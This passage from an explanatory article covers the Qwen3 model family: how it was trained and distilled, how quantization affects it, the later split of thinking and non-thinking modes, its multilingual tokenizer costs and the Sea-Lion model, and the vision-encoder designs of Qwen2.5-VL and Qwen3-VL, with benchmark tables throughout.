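The next stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning, used just 3,995 problems, all new to the model and as hard as possible while still being learnable. The model wrote many solutions to each problem, a checker graded them, and the team updated the model with GRPO, as it had with Qwen2.5. In 170 steps, the 235B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The team also controlled the model's entropy, which measures how varied its token choices are. If entropy falls too far, the model keeps writing nearly the same solution and has nothing new to learn from.

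To combine the two modes in one model, the team fine-tuned the reasoning model on examples with and without written reasoning. For the examples with reasoning, it had the model solve the original problems again and kept the good solutions, so that the new training wouldn't damage what the model had learned. The other examples were direct answers to a wide range of requests, including translation, creative writing and role-play.

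Users choose a mode by adding /think or /no_think to a message. The team randomly inserted these switches into training conversations, and the correct response always used the mode set by the latest one. Non-thinking examples contained an empty reasoning section. Developers can therefore force a direct answer by inserting the empty section themselves, so that the model continues as if its reasoning were already finished.

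**General reinforcement learning.** The last stage covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, using tools and answering from supplied documents. Fixed rules set the reward where a program could check the result. For other tasks, either Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored the response against a reference answer, or a reward model trained on human preferences scored it.

The effect of the later stages on Qwen3-32B in thinking mode was mixed:

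| Benchmark | After reasoning training | After merging | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming problems) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| ToolUse (Qwen's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| CounterFactQA (Qwen's own test of questions with false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |

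The model became much better at following instructions and using tools but slightly worse at the hardest mathematics and coding. The team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss. On another of the team's own tests, which switches modes mid-conversation, the score rose from 88.7 after merging to 98.9 after the last stage.

### Thinking budgets and what written reasoning adds

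Users can also limit how many tokens a Qwen3 model can use for reasoning. At the limit, the software cuts the reasoning off and inserts a sentence, written in the model's voice, saying that time is short and it must answer now. The model then answers from the reasoning it has done so far. The team had trained the model on complete reasoning and on none, and found that it could also handle partial reasoning without being trained to do so.

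On four benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science, the 235B model's scores rose smoothly as the team raised the limit. The technical report plots these results without listing them, but it does give scores for the two modes:

| Benchmark | 235B-A22B, non-thinking | 235B-A22B, thinking | 8B, non-thinking | 8B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 24.7 | 81.5 | 20.9 | 67.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 37.7 | 80.3 | 26.7 | 84.8 |
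| LiveCodeBench v5 | 35.3 | 70.7 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.9 | 71.1 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected version of MMLU) | 89.2 | 92.7 | 79.5 | 87.5 |
| IFEval | 83.2 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| RULER (finding facts in long texts) | 95.0 | 92.2 | 89.1 | 84.4 |

Written reasoning more than tripled the AIME 2025 scores of both the 8B and 235B models. With it, the 8B model did far better in mathematics, puzzles and coding than the 235B model did without it. It made little difference on IFEval and lowered scores on long texts. The coding comparison slightly favours written reasoning, because the team removed a restriction from the prompt to let the model reason more freely.

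Reasoning takes time, however. The team allowed up to 38,912 tokens for each AIME answer. At 84 tokens a second, the speed Qwen measured for Qwen2.5-7B, an answer of that length would take almost eight minutes. A company that wants to sort a million customer emails has little reason to pay for such long reasoning.

Qwen's claim in its launch post that "even a tiny model like Qwen3-4B" could rival Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also depends on written reasoning. In thinking mode, the 4B model scored 65.6 on AIME 2025, while the older model scored 15.0. On MMLU-Redux, the 4B model scored 83.7 with written reasoning and 77.3 without it, both below the older model's 86.8. The small model can replace the large one on problems it can work out step by step, but not on questions that require more knowledge.

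### Distilling the small models from the large ones

The team trained the other six models by distillation instead of repeating the four stages, with the large models as teachers and the small ones as students. Distillation had two phases and took about a tenth of the computing time.

In the off-policy phase, the teachers answered a set of questions in both modes, and the students trained on those answers as if they were ordinary text. This teaches a student the format, basic reasoning and how to switch modes. But the student trains only on the teachers' writing, so when it later makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation its training never covered.

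The on-policy phase corrects this. The student writes an answer itself, in one mode or the other. At each token, the teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token at that point. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's by reducing the KL divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

where P and Q are the two models' probabilities for token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the models agree completely. If a student takes a wrong turn halfway through a proof, the teacher's probabilities at that point show what a stronger model would write next, such as a correction.

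The team compared this with reinforcement learning on the 8B model. Both runs started from the same model after its off-policy phase and used only mathematics and coding questions.

| Training of the 8B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
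| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every benchmark with a tenth of the GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for one hour). On AIME 2025, distillation gained 22.7 points and reinforcement learning gained 12.7. This is probably because the student model learns more from each answer in distillation, where a teacher model gives it a detailed correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, a checker gives one mark for a whole solution, which may be thousands of tokens long, and the model has to discover by trial and error which steps earned it.

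The comparison doesn't include training the teacher. Somebody first has to train a strong model by the slow method, so distillation can't replace reinforcement learning at the top of the family. Distillation makes sense when a developer wants many sizes, as the Qwen team did with six students for two teachers. A company that wanted only one 8B model and had no teacher would have to train a teacher for that single model.

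The team also measured the share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts. On AIME 2024, this share stayed at 90.0% after reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% after distillation. On AIME 2025, it stayed at 83.3% after reinforcement learning and rose to 86.7% after distillation. The team concludes that distillation expands the range of problems the model can solve, while reinforcement learning doesn't. But each exam has 30 problems, so each gain represents only one more problem solved.

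After reinforcement learning, the model solved the same number of problems as before but did so more reliably, and its average scores rose by more than 12 points. This fits the suspicion from the random-reward studies that this kind of training mostly strengthens abilities a model already has.

The distilled models did well against older and larger ones. In thinking mode, Qwen3-30B-A3B matched QwQ-32B with a tenth of the active parameters, scoring 70.9 to QwQ's 69.5 on AIME 2025 and 65.8 to 65.6 on GPQA-Diamond. But distillation has limits for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 15.1 on AIME 2025 and 27.9 on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would get 25.

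### Compressed Qwen3 models

Many people who run these models at home use quantized copies. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*, tested how much quality this costs. They are mostly at Beihang University, with colleagues at Xidian University and ETH Zürich, and they applied five standard methods at 1 to 8 bits per parameter. These are their MMLU scores for the base models with AWQ, a method that protects the weights that matter most to the output:

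| Base model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 52.3 | 52.3 | 47.3 | 26.5 | 24.5 |
| 1.7B | 61.0 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 40.5 | 24.9 |
| 4B | 73.0 | 72.8 | 69.2 | 51.6 | 25.3 |
| 8B | 76.7 | 76.6 | 73.8 | 57.7 | 24.8 |
| 14B | 80.7 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 23.8 |

At 8 bits the models lost almost nothing on MMLU. At 4 bits the 14B lost 2 points and the 0.6B lost 5. At 3 bits most of them were badly damaged, and at 2 bits all five scored about 25%, which is what random guessing would get on four-option questions.

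For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits is usually a better choice than a smaller one at 8 bits. The 14B model at 4 bits takes up roughly as much space as the 8B at 8 bits and scores 78.7, compared with 76.6 for the 8B. The advantage disappears at 3 bits, where the 14B scores lower than the 8B at 4 bits.

Zheng and colleagues also tried SmoothQuant, which compresses the numbers that pass between layers as well as the weights. With 8 bits for both, the 8B base model scored 75.5. Cutting only the weights to 4 bits lowered the score to 61.6, and with 4 bits for both it was no better than guessing. Most people who run a model at home compress only the weights, so these results matter more to companies that want faster servers.

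The researchers report that Qwen3 degrades more than Llama 3 at 3 bits. They measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next token expressed as a number of equally likely choices. With 3-bit AWQ, perplexity rose from 9.2 to 11.6 for Llama 3 8B and from 10.4 to 23.8 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers suggest that longer pretraining leaves fewer redundant parameters, so each one that loses precision does more damage. That is plausible for models trained on 36 trillion tokens, but the 23.8 looks doubtful. The same paper lists 14.4 for the same model with a coarser version of 3-bit AWQ, which should have given a higher perplexity. With 14.4, Qwen3 would still degrade more than Llama 3, but by a much smaller margin.

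These tests used multiple-choice questions and short passages, not long written reasoning. A slightly wrong probability often does no harm in such tests, but over a chain of 20,000 tokens, small errors have far more chances to cause mistakes in the reasoning. The scores may therefore understate how much compression harms performance in thinking mode.

### Why the 2507 versions separated the modes

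The team preferred a single set of weights for both modes for less than three months. On 21 July 2025 it released Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which only answers directly, and four days later a Thinking-2507 version, which always reasons first. According to Qwen's release log, matching pairs followed for 30B-A3B at the end of July and for 4B on 6 August. The other five sizes kept the original design. The new versions also doubled the longest context window to 262,144 tokens, without needing YaRN.

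The Qwen team announced, "we decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode", according to Nebius (2025), a cloud company that offers the models. The team said that training separate models with and without written reasoning would give the best quality.

Junyang Lin, who led the Qwen team at the time, later wrote in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that the team had hoped for a model that would decide for itself how much reasoning a question needed. The difficulty was the training data, because good direct answers are short, fast and strictly formatted, while good reasoning explores alternatives and uses more tokens on harder problems. Lin argues that unless developers choose the mixture very carefully, the reasoning becomes bloated and indecisive and the direct answers become less crisp and less reliable. He admits that the team "did not get everything right" when it tried to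 balance merging the modes with improving the quality and variety of its post-training data.

The other reason was that many customers used Qwen for large batches of routine work, such as rewriting text, labelling it or extracting data from it. They had no use for a thinking mode and wanted a cheap model that followed instructions.

The updated 235B models scored much higher than the April version, according to the model cards for Qwen's Instruct and Qwen's Thinking releases:

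| Benchmark | April, non-thinking | Instruct-2507 | April, thinking | Thinking-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 24.7 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 10.0 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 83.9 |
| GPQA | 62.9 | 77.5 | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in many fields) | 48.2 | 62.6 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 84.4 |

On the last three benchmarks, the new model, which has no thinking mode, beat the old one in thinking mode. It also outscored Moonshot's Kimi K2, released less than two weeks earlier, on 20 of the 28 benchmarks on the card. The thinking version came close to the best closed models of the time. It scored 92.3 on AIME 2025, against 92.7 for OpenAI's o4-mini, and 81.1 on GPQA, against 86.4 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

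The separation doesn't explain all of these gains, because the team also had three more months to improve its data and training. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the direct-answer model's score rose from 12.2 to 54.3, ahead of GPT-4o at 40.3. Giving a model only one way of answering shouldn't teach it that many new facts, so the team must have changed something else, most likely the training data.

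The "non-thinking" Instruct-2507 doesn't produce a separate reasoning section, but it can still work through a problem in its answer. The model card recommends asking it to reason step by step in mathematics and allowing up to 16,384 tokens for most questions. Some of the jump on AIME 2025 probably comes from longer worked answers, which narrows the real difference between the two versions.

Qwen's published tests don't settle whether merging had been a mistake. For the 32B model, the merging stage lowered the score by 1.9 points on AIME 2024, or about half a problem, and by 1.2 points on LiveCodeBench. Merging may have harmed direct answers more, as Lin suggests, but the team never published a direct-answer version of the April model for comparison. By contrast, Anthropic had already combined the modes in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek did so later in 2025 with V3.1. Lin still considers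 a combined model the right goal, provided that it offers a smooth range of effort rather than a switch between two distinct behaviors.

### Downloads of the small Qwen3 models

In February 2026, six Qwen3 models of between 0.6B and 8B parameters were downloaded 32.9 million times, including their quantized versions. Lambert and Brand compare this with 32.8 million downloads for all the models they tracked from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. The six are less than a tenth of the 66 models Lambert and Brand count in the Qwen3 family, but they accounted for about a fifth of Qwen's downloads that month.

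Qwen's advantage on this measure may have shrunk over the winter. In December, Interconnects found that five small Qwen3 models were ahead of the same six organisations. By February it took six models and their quantized versions to match them, although Qwen's total downloads had grown by three quarters. The rivals were growing too, and much of Qwen's growth must have come from other models.

The most efficient design, 30B-A3B, wasn't the most popular. By late May 2026, the dense Qwen3-32B had 34.1 million downloads and the 14B had 17.1 million, but no version of 30B-A3B was among the ten most downloaded models of its size, so each had at most 15.5 million. Its downloads are spread over the original, the two 2507 versions and their compressed copies, so the combined figure could be much higher. The memory it needs may also put people off, since someone who can run a dense 14B model comfortably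 may not have room for 30 billion parameters.

Quality also doesn't explain which small models people download. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B beats the far more popular Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct 64.4 to 50.7 on MMLU-Redux and 68.2 to 42.5 on IFEval. Qwen3-0.6B scores only 44.6 on MMLU-Redux in the same mode, but it is the most downloaded text model in the Qwen3 family.

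## Support for 119 languages and dialects

Qwen3's training data includes 119 languages and dialects. Qwen2.5 had 29, and *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) gives 201 for Qwen3.5. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* doesn't break down the 36 trillion training tokens by language, so some of the 119 may have had very little text, and Qwen3 may not be equally good in all of them.

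The Qwen team's choice of tests gives a better idea of which languages it worked on. Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, exists in 122 language varieties, but the team ran it in 80 and left out the rest as "unoptimized". Half of the 80 are Indo-European. Six are forms of Arabic, and Simplified and Traditional Chinese count separately. Only Swahili, Afrikaans and Cape Verdean Creole come from sub-Saharan Africa. The team also dropped Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, from a test of general knowledge.

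### Gathering and labelling the text

The team collected more text in the languages it already covered and added about 90 new ones, but it hasn't named its sources. It designed its data-labelling system to work in many languages. That probably matters most for languages with little text online, where a quality filter built for English could easily discard good pages. All the models trained on the 119 languages in the first and longest stage of pretraining. During instruction training, the team added translation exercises to improve the models in languages with little text.

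### The same sentence in English and Telugu

The Qwen team added the new languages to Qwen3 but kept essentially the same tokenizer it had used since 2023, with a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. The tokenizer splits text in poorly covered languages into short pieces, sometimes single bytes, and one Hindi or Telugu character takes three bytes.

*Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026) used Qwen2.5's tokenizer to count the tokens in 1,997 news sentences that professionals had translated from English. That tokenizer has only four fewer tokens than Qwen3's. The last column below shows how many such sentences fit into 32,768 tokens, Qwen2.5's default context limit.

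| Language | Tokens per sentence | Multiple of English | Sentences that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.6 | 1.0 | 1,232 |
| Chinese | 27.2 | 1.0 | 1,205 |
| Vietnamese | 38.1 | 1.4 | 860 |
| Arabic | 44.2 | 1.7 | 741 |
| Swahili | 51.5 | 1.9 | 636 |
| Hindi | 121.2 | 4.6 | 270 |
| Tamil | 170.4 | 6.4 | 192 |
| Telugu | 182.4 | 6.9 | 180 |

A service that charges by the token would therefore charge almost seven times as much for the average sentence in Telugu as in English. Qwen2.5-7B, which Qwen measured at 84 tokens a second, would need 2.2 seconds to write the sentence in Telugu and 0.3 seconds in English. The stored keys and values would take up about 10.5 megabytes for the Telugu sentence and 1.5 for the English one.

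Other tokenizers have the same problem. *Languages are Modalities* (2025) cites a sentence that takes 16 tokens in English and 104 in Khmer with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2. But some tokenizers handle Indian languages much more efficiently than Qwen2.5's does. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) found that Hindi takes 4.43 times as many tokens as English with Qwen2.5, 2.81 times with DeepSeek-V3 and 1.57 times with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The ratio is 4.78 for cl100k, the OpenAI vocabulary that Qwen started from, so the weakness probably came from there. Typing Hindi in Latin letters, as many people do, cuts the number of tokens by more than half with Qwen2.5.

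*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a new Tamil model, suggests one cause. Qwen's tokenizer cuts text into words before it merges characters, and its rule allows only letters inside a word. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, classes Tamil vowel signs as marks, not letters, so the rule cuts Tamil words at each vowel sign, and the tokenizer can't merge across a cut. Hindi and Telugu vowel signs are also marks, so the rule should affect them the same way. The Agaram developers didn't measure how many of the extra tokens the rule causes.

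Whether Qwen3 supports a language is a poor guide to how many tokens its text needs. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found that Odia, a supported language of eastern India, takes about ten times as many tokens as English. Odia and Burmese, which Qwen3 also supports, both need more tokens than Māori and Amharic, which it doesn't support. They also found that a language's script predicts its token count better than how well-resourced the language is. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) tested 11 tokenizers, including Qwen3's, on African languages and found that text in the Ethiopic script, which Amharic uses, and in N'Ko, a West African script, needed the most extra tokens.

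The Qwen team has since enlarged the vocabulary. Qwen3.6's tokenizer has 248,044 entries and uses about 17% fewer tokens than Qwen2.5's to encode the same text in roughly 200 languages, according to figures in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026).

### Results by language and model size

The Qwen team published results for 12 individual languages, all of them widely used. These are some of the thinking-mode scores on MMMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam:

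| Language | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 48.8 | 64.5 | 75.7 | 79.2 | 82.8 | 86.7 |
| Indonesian | 46.6 | 61.2 | 72.3 | 77.7 | 82.0 | 87.2 |
| Japanese | 45.1 | 61.8 | 72.5 | 74.9 | 80.2 | 84.8 |
| Korean | 41.5 | 57.8 | 68.8 | 74.7 | 79.2 | 84.7 |
| Arabic | 38.9 | 53.2 | 67.7 | 74.4 | 80.1 | 83.6 |

Arabic trails Spanish by about 10 points in the 0.6B model and by only 3 in the largest one. For less widely used languages, the team reports Belebele averages by language family. The Qwen3 scores are again for thinking mode.

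| Language family (number tested) | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European (40) | 85.5 | 69.7 | 82.2 | 88.6 | 90.7 |
| Uralic, such as Finnish (3) | 87.0 | 70.3 | 83.0 | 91.0 | 91.3 |
| Austronesian, such as Javanese (7) | 70.6 | 58.6 | 73.0 | 82.4 | 86.7 |
| Turkic, such as Kazakh (4) | 80.8 | 57.8 | 76.3 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| Dravidian, such as Tamil (4) | 67.8 | 52.8 | 74.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 |
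| Tai-Kadai: Thai and Lao (2) | 74.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

The 1.7B model scores 21 points lower than the 32B model in the Indo-European and Uralic languages, and about 30 points lower in the Turkic, Dravidian and Tai-Kadai languages. The averages hide differences within families, since the Indo-European group includes Odia and Sindhi as well as English and Spanish.

The new training data clearly helped. Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-32B by 5 points in the Indo-European languages and by 17 in the Dravidian ones. Little of the 17-point gain comes from written reasoning, because Qwen3-32B scores 84.0 in the Dravidian languages without it. A large model can evidently understand a language even when its tokenizer needs many tokens to represent the text.

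Qwen3-32B outperforms Google's Gemma 3 27B, which doesn't write out its reasoning, in eight of the ten language families the team tested. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B outperforms Gemma in four.

Some scores for single languages are very noisy. To save time, the team used only a tenth of the questions in INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge. Every German score on it is a multiple of one fourteenth, so the German part probably had 14 questions. Qwen3-1.7B scored 64.3 on them, ahead of Google's far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 50.0. Qwen3-235B-A22B beats Gemini by 74.0 to 69.0 in the team's German average, but Gemini would be slightly ahead without those 14 questions.

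### Independent tests in 2025 and 2026

Translation scores published in May 2026 also show that quality drops more in less-resourced languages when models are small. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) includes BLEU scores for the 2507 thinking versions of two Qwen3 models. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. Its scores aren't directly comparable across languages, but the drop from the larger model to the smaller one is informative.

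| Translation | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-4B | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 39.3 | 36.7 | 7% |
| English to German | 33.6 | 29.3 | 13% |
| Tamil to English | 22.7 | 18.3 | 20% |
| Khmer to English | 17.8 | 11.2 | 37% |
| English to Tamil | 8.3 | 4.3 | 48% |

Both models are also much worse at writing Tamil than at translating from it, a weakness that a reading test like Belebele can't detect.

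*Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) compares models by the gap between their best and worst languages. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B had a gap of 27.4 points across English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi. Adding Yoruba widened it to 73.0 points. With Yoruba included, Qwen3-8B had the widest gap of the six models on all three tests, partly because it is strong in other languages; a model that is poor in every language has a small gap. Even so, Qwen3's reputation as a multilingual model is not a reliable guide to how well it handles Yoruba.

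Larger models don't reliably close the gap between English and low-resource languages. *MuBench* (2025), a test in 61 languages, found that the gap starts to shrink only when a model's English score is close to the maximum. This may explain why the language families are so close together in Qwen3-32B's Belebele results, where the best scores are already above 90. *MuBench* also found Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-72B strong and well balanced across tasks, while Gemma did better on stories and common sense.

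The gap between English and other languages can grow on harder tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models as agents in 11 languages. The 35B-A3B model scored 8.1 points higher in English than its average across the other ten languages, and the much larger 397B-A17B scored 12.7 points higher. Hindi and Japanese had the lowest scores at every model size. Japanese has plenty of text online and takes fairly few tokens to encode, so neither scarce data nor the tokenizer can fully explain the gap.

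### Why AI Singapore built Sea-Lion on Qwen

Sea-Lion, short for Southeast Asian Languages In One Network, is a family of language models from AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme. The project began in 2023 and belongs to a S$70 million national programme, according to Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. Computer Weekly reports that it was created to counter the English bias of mainstream models, which often struggle with the region's less-resourced languages.

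In November 2025, Alibaba Cloud announced a version of AI Singapore's Sea-Lion model based on Qwen3-32B in *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025). TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented this as a move away from Meta. That simplifies the history a little, because the previous generation of Sea-Lion had one version built on Meta's Llama and another on Google's Gemma.

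AI Singapore's model card, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces in *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT (Instruct model)* (2025), describes two stages of training:

1. **More pretraining.** Qwen3-32B trained on about 100 billion additional tokens in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Filipino, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. They came from a collection of over a trillion tokens. The addition is less than 0.3% of what Qwen3 had already seen, but it averages about 14 billion tokens per language.
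2. **Instruction training.** The model then trained on roughly 8 million pairs of questions and answers.

Alibaba Cloud provided technical support, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and ran the evaluation. The model card lists Qwen3's support for over 100 languages and its reasoning ability as the reasons for choosing it.

Alibaba Cloud claims significant improvements in multilingual accuracy and understanding of cultural context. It also says the model can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. This must mean a compressed copy, since the 16-bit weights of a 32B model take up about 65 gigabytes. At launch the model ranked first among open models of under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. The rank doesn't show how much the extra training contributed, because Qwen3-32B was already strong in several of these languages.

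Regional training can also make a model worse. Sailor2-8B is another Southeast Asian model, which other developers built from Qwen2.5-7B. When the MuBench developers tested it, it did worse than Qwen2.5-7B across a broad range of tasks. The MuBench developers suspect that specialised training weakened its other languages.

AI Singapore used Qwen again for a later version. Featherless AI's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (2026) dates it to 14 May 2026, and AI Singapore's model card of the same name lists Qwen3.6-27B as the starting point. The new version keeps that model's tokenizer and so has the larger vocabulary.

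### Language coverage and downloads

There is no direct evidence that language coverage increased Qwen's downloads. Hugging Face's download counts don't record which language people use a model in. Sea-Lion is a clear case of an institution choosing Qwen for its language support, but one institution needs only a few downloads.

Indirect evidence suggests that language coverage was not a major cause of Qwen's downloads. Google trained Gemma 3 on more than 140 languages, compared with Qwen3's 119, but in Hugging Face's August count, Google's 2026 downloads were about a fifth of Qwen's. Qwen2.5, with 29 languages, still had more downloads than Qwen3 in Lambert and Brand's May 2026 ranking. Qwen's strength in Chinese may have attracted more users than the long list of other languages, although many developers in China probably use ModelScope, whose downloads Hugging Face doesn't count.

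Most downloads are also of small models, whose performance drops the most in less-resourced languages. Even among small models, users generally haven't switched to the more multilingual ones. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B scores 43.3 on Belebele in the Dravidian languages, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scores 28.6, barely better than guessing. Yet the older Qwen2.5 model has more than four times as many downloads.

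## The vision and audio models

The most downloaded Qwen model in Lambert and Brand's May 2026 ranking, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, accepts images and video as well as text. In Qwen's vision models, a vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, a small network called the merger converts those lists into tokens, and an ordinary Qwen language model processes the tokens together with the text. The audio models work in much the same way but use an encoder for sound, and the newer ones can also generate speech.

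### How Qwen2.5-VL turns an image into tokens

The first Qwen-VL, from 2023, resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels and represented each with the same number of tokens, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). A scanned page loses most of its small print at that size. Qwen2-VL introduced dynamic resolution, in which a larger image produces more tokens, and later versions kept it.

*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how this works:

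1. The software adjusts the image's height and width to multiples of 28 pixels. Apart from that, the image keeps its own size and shape.
2. The vision encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and represents each patch as a list of 1,280 numbers.
3. The patches pass through 32 layers. In 28 of them, attention compares a patch only with others in the same window, which holds at most 8 by 8 patches. The other four layers compare every patch with every other.
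4. The merger joins each block of 2 by 2 patches into one list of 5,120 numbers. A two-layer network then converts that list into a single token, which has 3,584 numbers in the 7B model, the same as a text token.

Each token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels. If H and W are the height and width after resizing, then

tokens = (H / 28) × (W / 28)

A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, for example, is 68.6 units of 28 pixels wide and 38.6 high. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 69 by 39, so the software resizes the screenshot to 1,932 by 1,092 pixels. The encoder cuts it into 138 × 78 = 10,764 patches, and the merger turns those into 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. The same calculation for some other common images gives:

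| Image | Size in pixels | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small web picture | 448 × 448 | 256 |
| Full-HD screenshot | 1,920 × 1,080 | 2,691 |
| A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch | 1,240 × 1,754 | 2,772 |
| 12-megapixel phone photo | 4,032 × 3,024 | 15,552 |

A full page of English has about 3,000 characters, or 750 to 1,000 tokens, so reading it as an image takes roughly three times as many tokens as reading it as text. The phone photo would fill almost half of a 32,768-token context, and its stored keys and values would take about 0.9 gigabytes in the 7B model. Developers therefore have good reason to shrink large photos first.

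Comparing all 10,764 patches of the screenshot with each other takes 116 million comparisons per layer. Limiting the comparisons to windows of 64 patches cuts that to at most 0.7 million.

### Positions in space and time

A text token needs one number to record its position in a sequence. An image token needs two, for row and column, and a video token needs a third for time. Since Qwen2-VL, the team has divided the rotary position embeddings among these three dimensions. For text, all three numbers are the same, so the method works as it does in a text-only model. In a still image, the time number stays constant while the other two give the token's row and column.

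Each row of the screenshot has 69 tokens, so a token directly below another comes 69 places later in the sequence. With separate codes for height and width, the model treats the two tokens as one step apart.

For video, the encoder combines each pair of consecutive frames into one set of tokens, which halves the number of tokens. Qwen2-VL numbered the frames in order, so the position codes were the same whether the frames were a tenth of a second or ten seconds apart. Qwen2.5-VL bases the time part of the codes on actual time, so a longer gap between frames gives a larger gap in the codes.

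*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL's encoder never compares one group of frames with another, even in the four layers that don't use windowed attention. The encoder therefore can't track movement beyond a single group, and the language model has to work out from the tokens how a scene changes over time.

### What Qwen3-VL changed

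Qwen3-VL followed in September and October 2025, in sizes from 2B to 235B-A22B. The team had trained Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder from scratch, but for Qwen3-VL it took Google's SigLIP-2 encoder and trained it further on images of different sizes. The 2B and 4B models use a version of the encoder with about 300 million parameters, and the others use one with about 400 million. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes several other changes.

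In Qwen2.5-VL, the language model receives only the output of the vision encoder's last layer, which may have lost fine detail. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the image tokens in the language model's first three layers. This method, called DeepStack, adds no tokens, so an image takes up no more of the context window. In a test on an internal model, it raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 74.7 to 76.0 and the score on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, from 89.5 to 91.1.

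Qwen3-VL also marks time in video with a short written timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. The timestamps replace clock-based position numbers, which become very large and widely spaced in long videos. To teach the model to use those numbers, the team needed training videos at many different frame rates. The timestamps take up a few extra tokens.

The older position codes had another weakness in long videos. Each attention head rotates 64 pairs of numbers at different speeds, and the original method used the 16 fastest for time, according to *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). With Qwen2.5's settings, even the slowest of those 16 completes a full turn in about 160 steps, or 6.4 seconds in Qwen2.5-Omni, a related model in which each step is 40 milliseconds. Qwen3-VL instead gives time, height and width each a mixture of fast and slow rotations.

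The context window grew to 262,144 tokens. The team trained on about a trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192 and another trillion in sequences of 32,768, then finished with 100 billion tokens at the full length, mostly long videos and documents. To test this, the team hid one important frame in a long video and asked the largest model about it. The model found the frame every time in videos of up to 30 minutes. After the team extended the context window further with YaRN, the model found it 99.5% of the time in videos of about two hours.

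This test shows that the model can find a scene in a long video, but not that it can see small details in that scene. Half an hour of video at one frame per second has 1,800 frames, which leaves about 146 tokens for each frame. Qwen2.5-VL uses 18 times as many tokens for a single screenshot.

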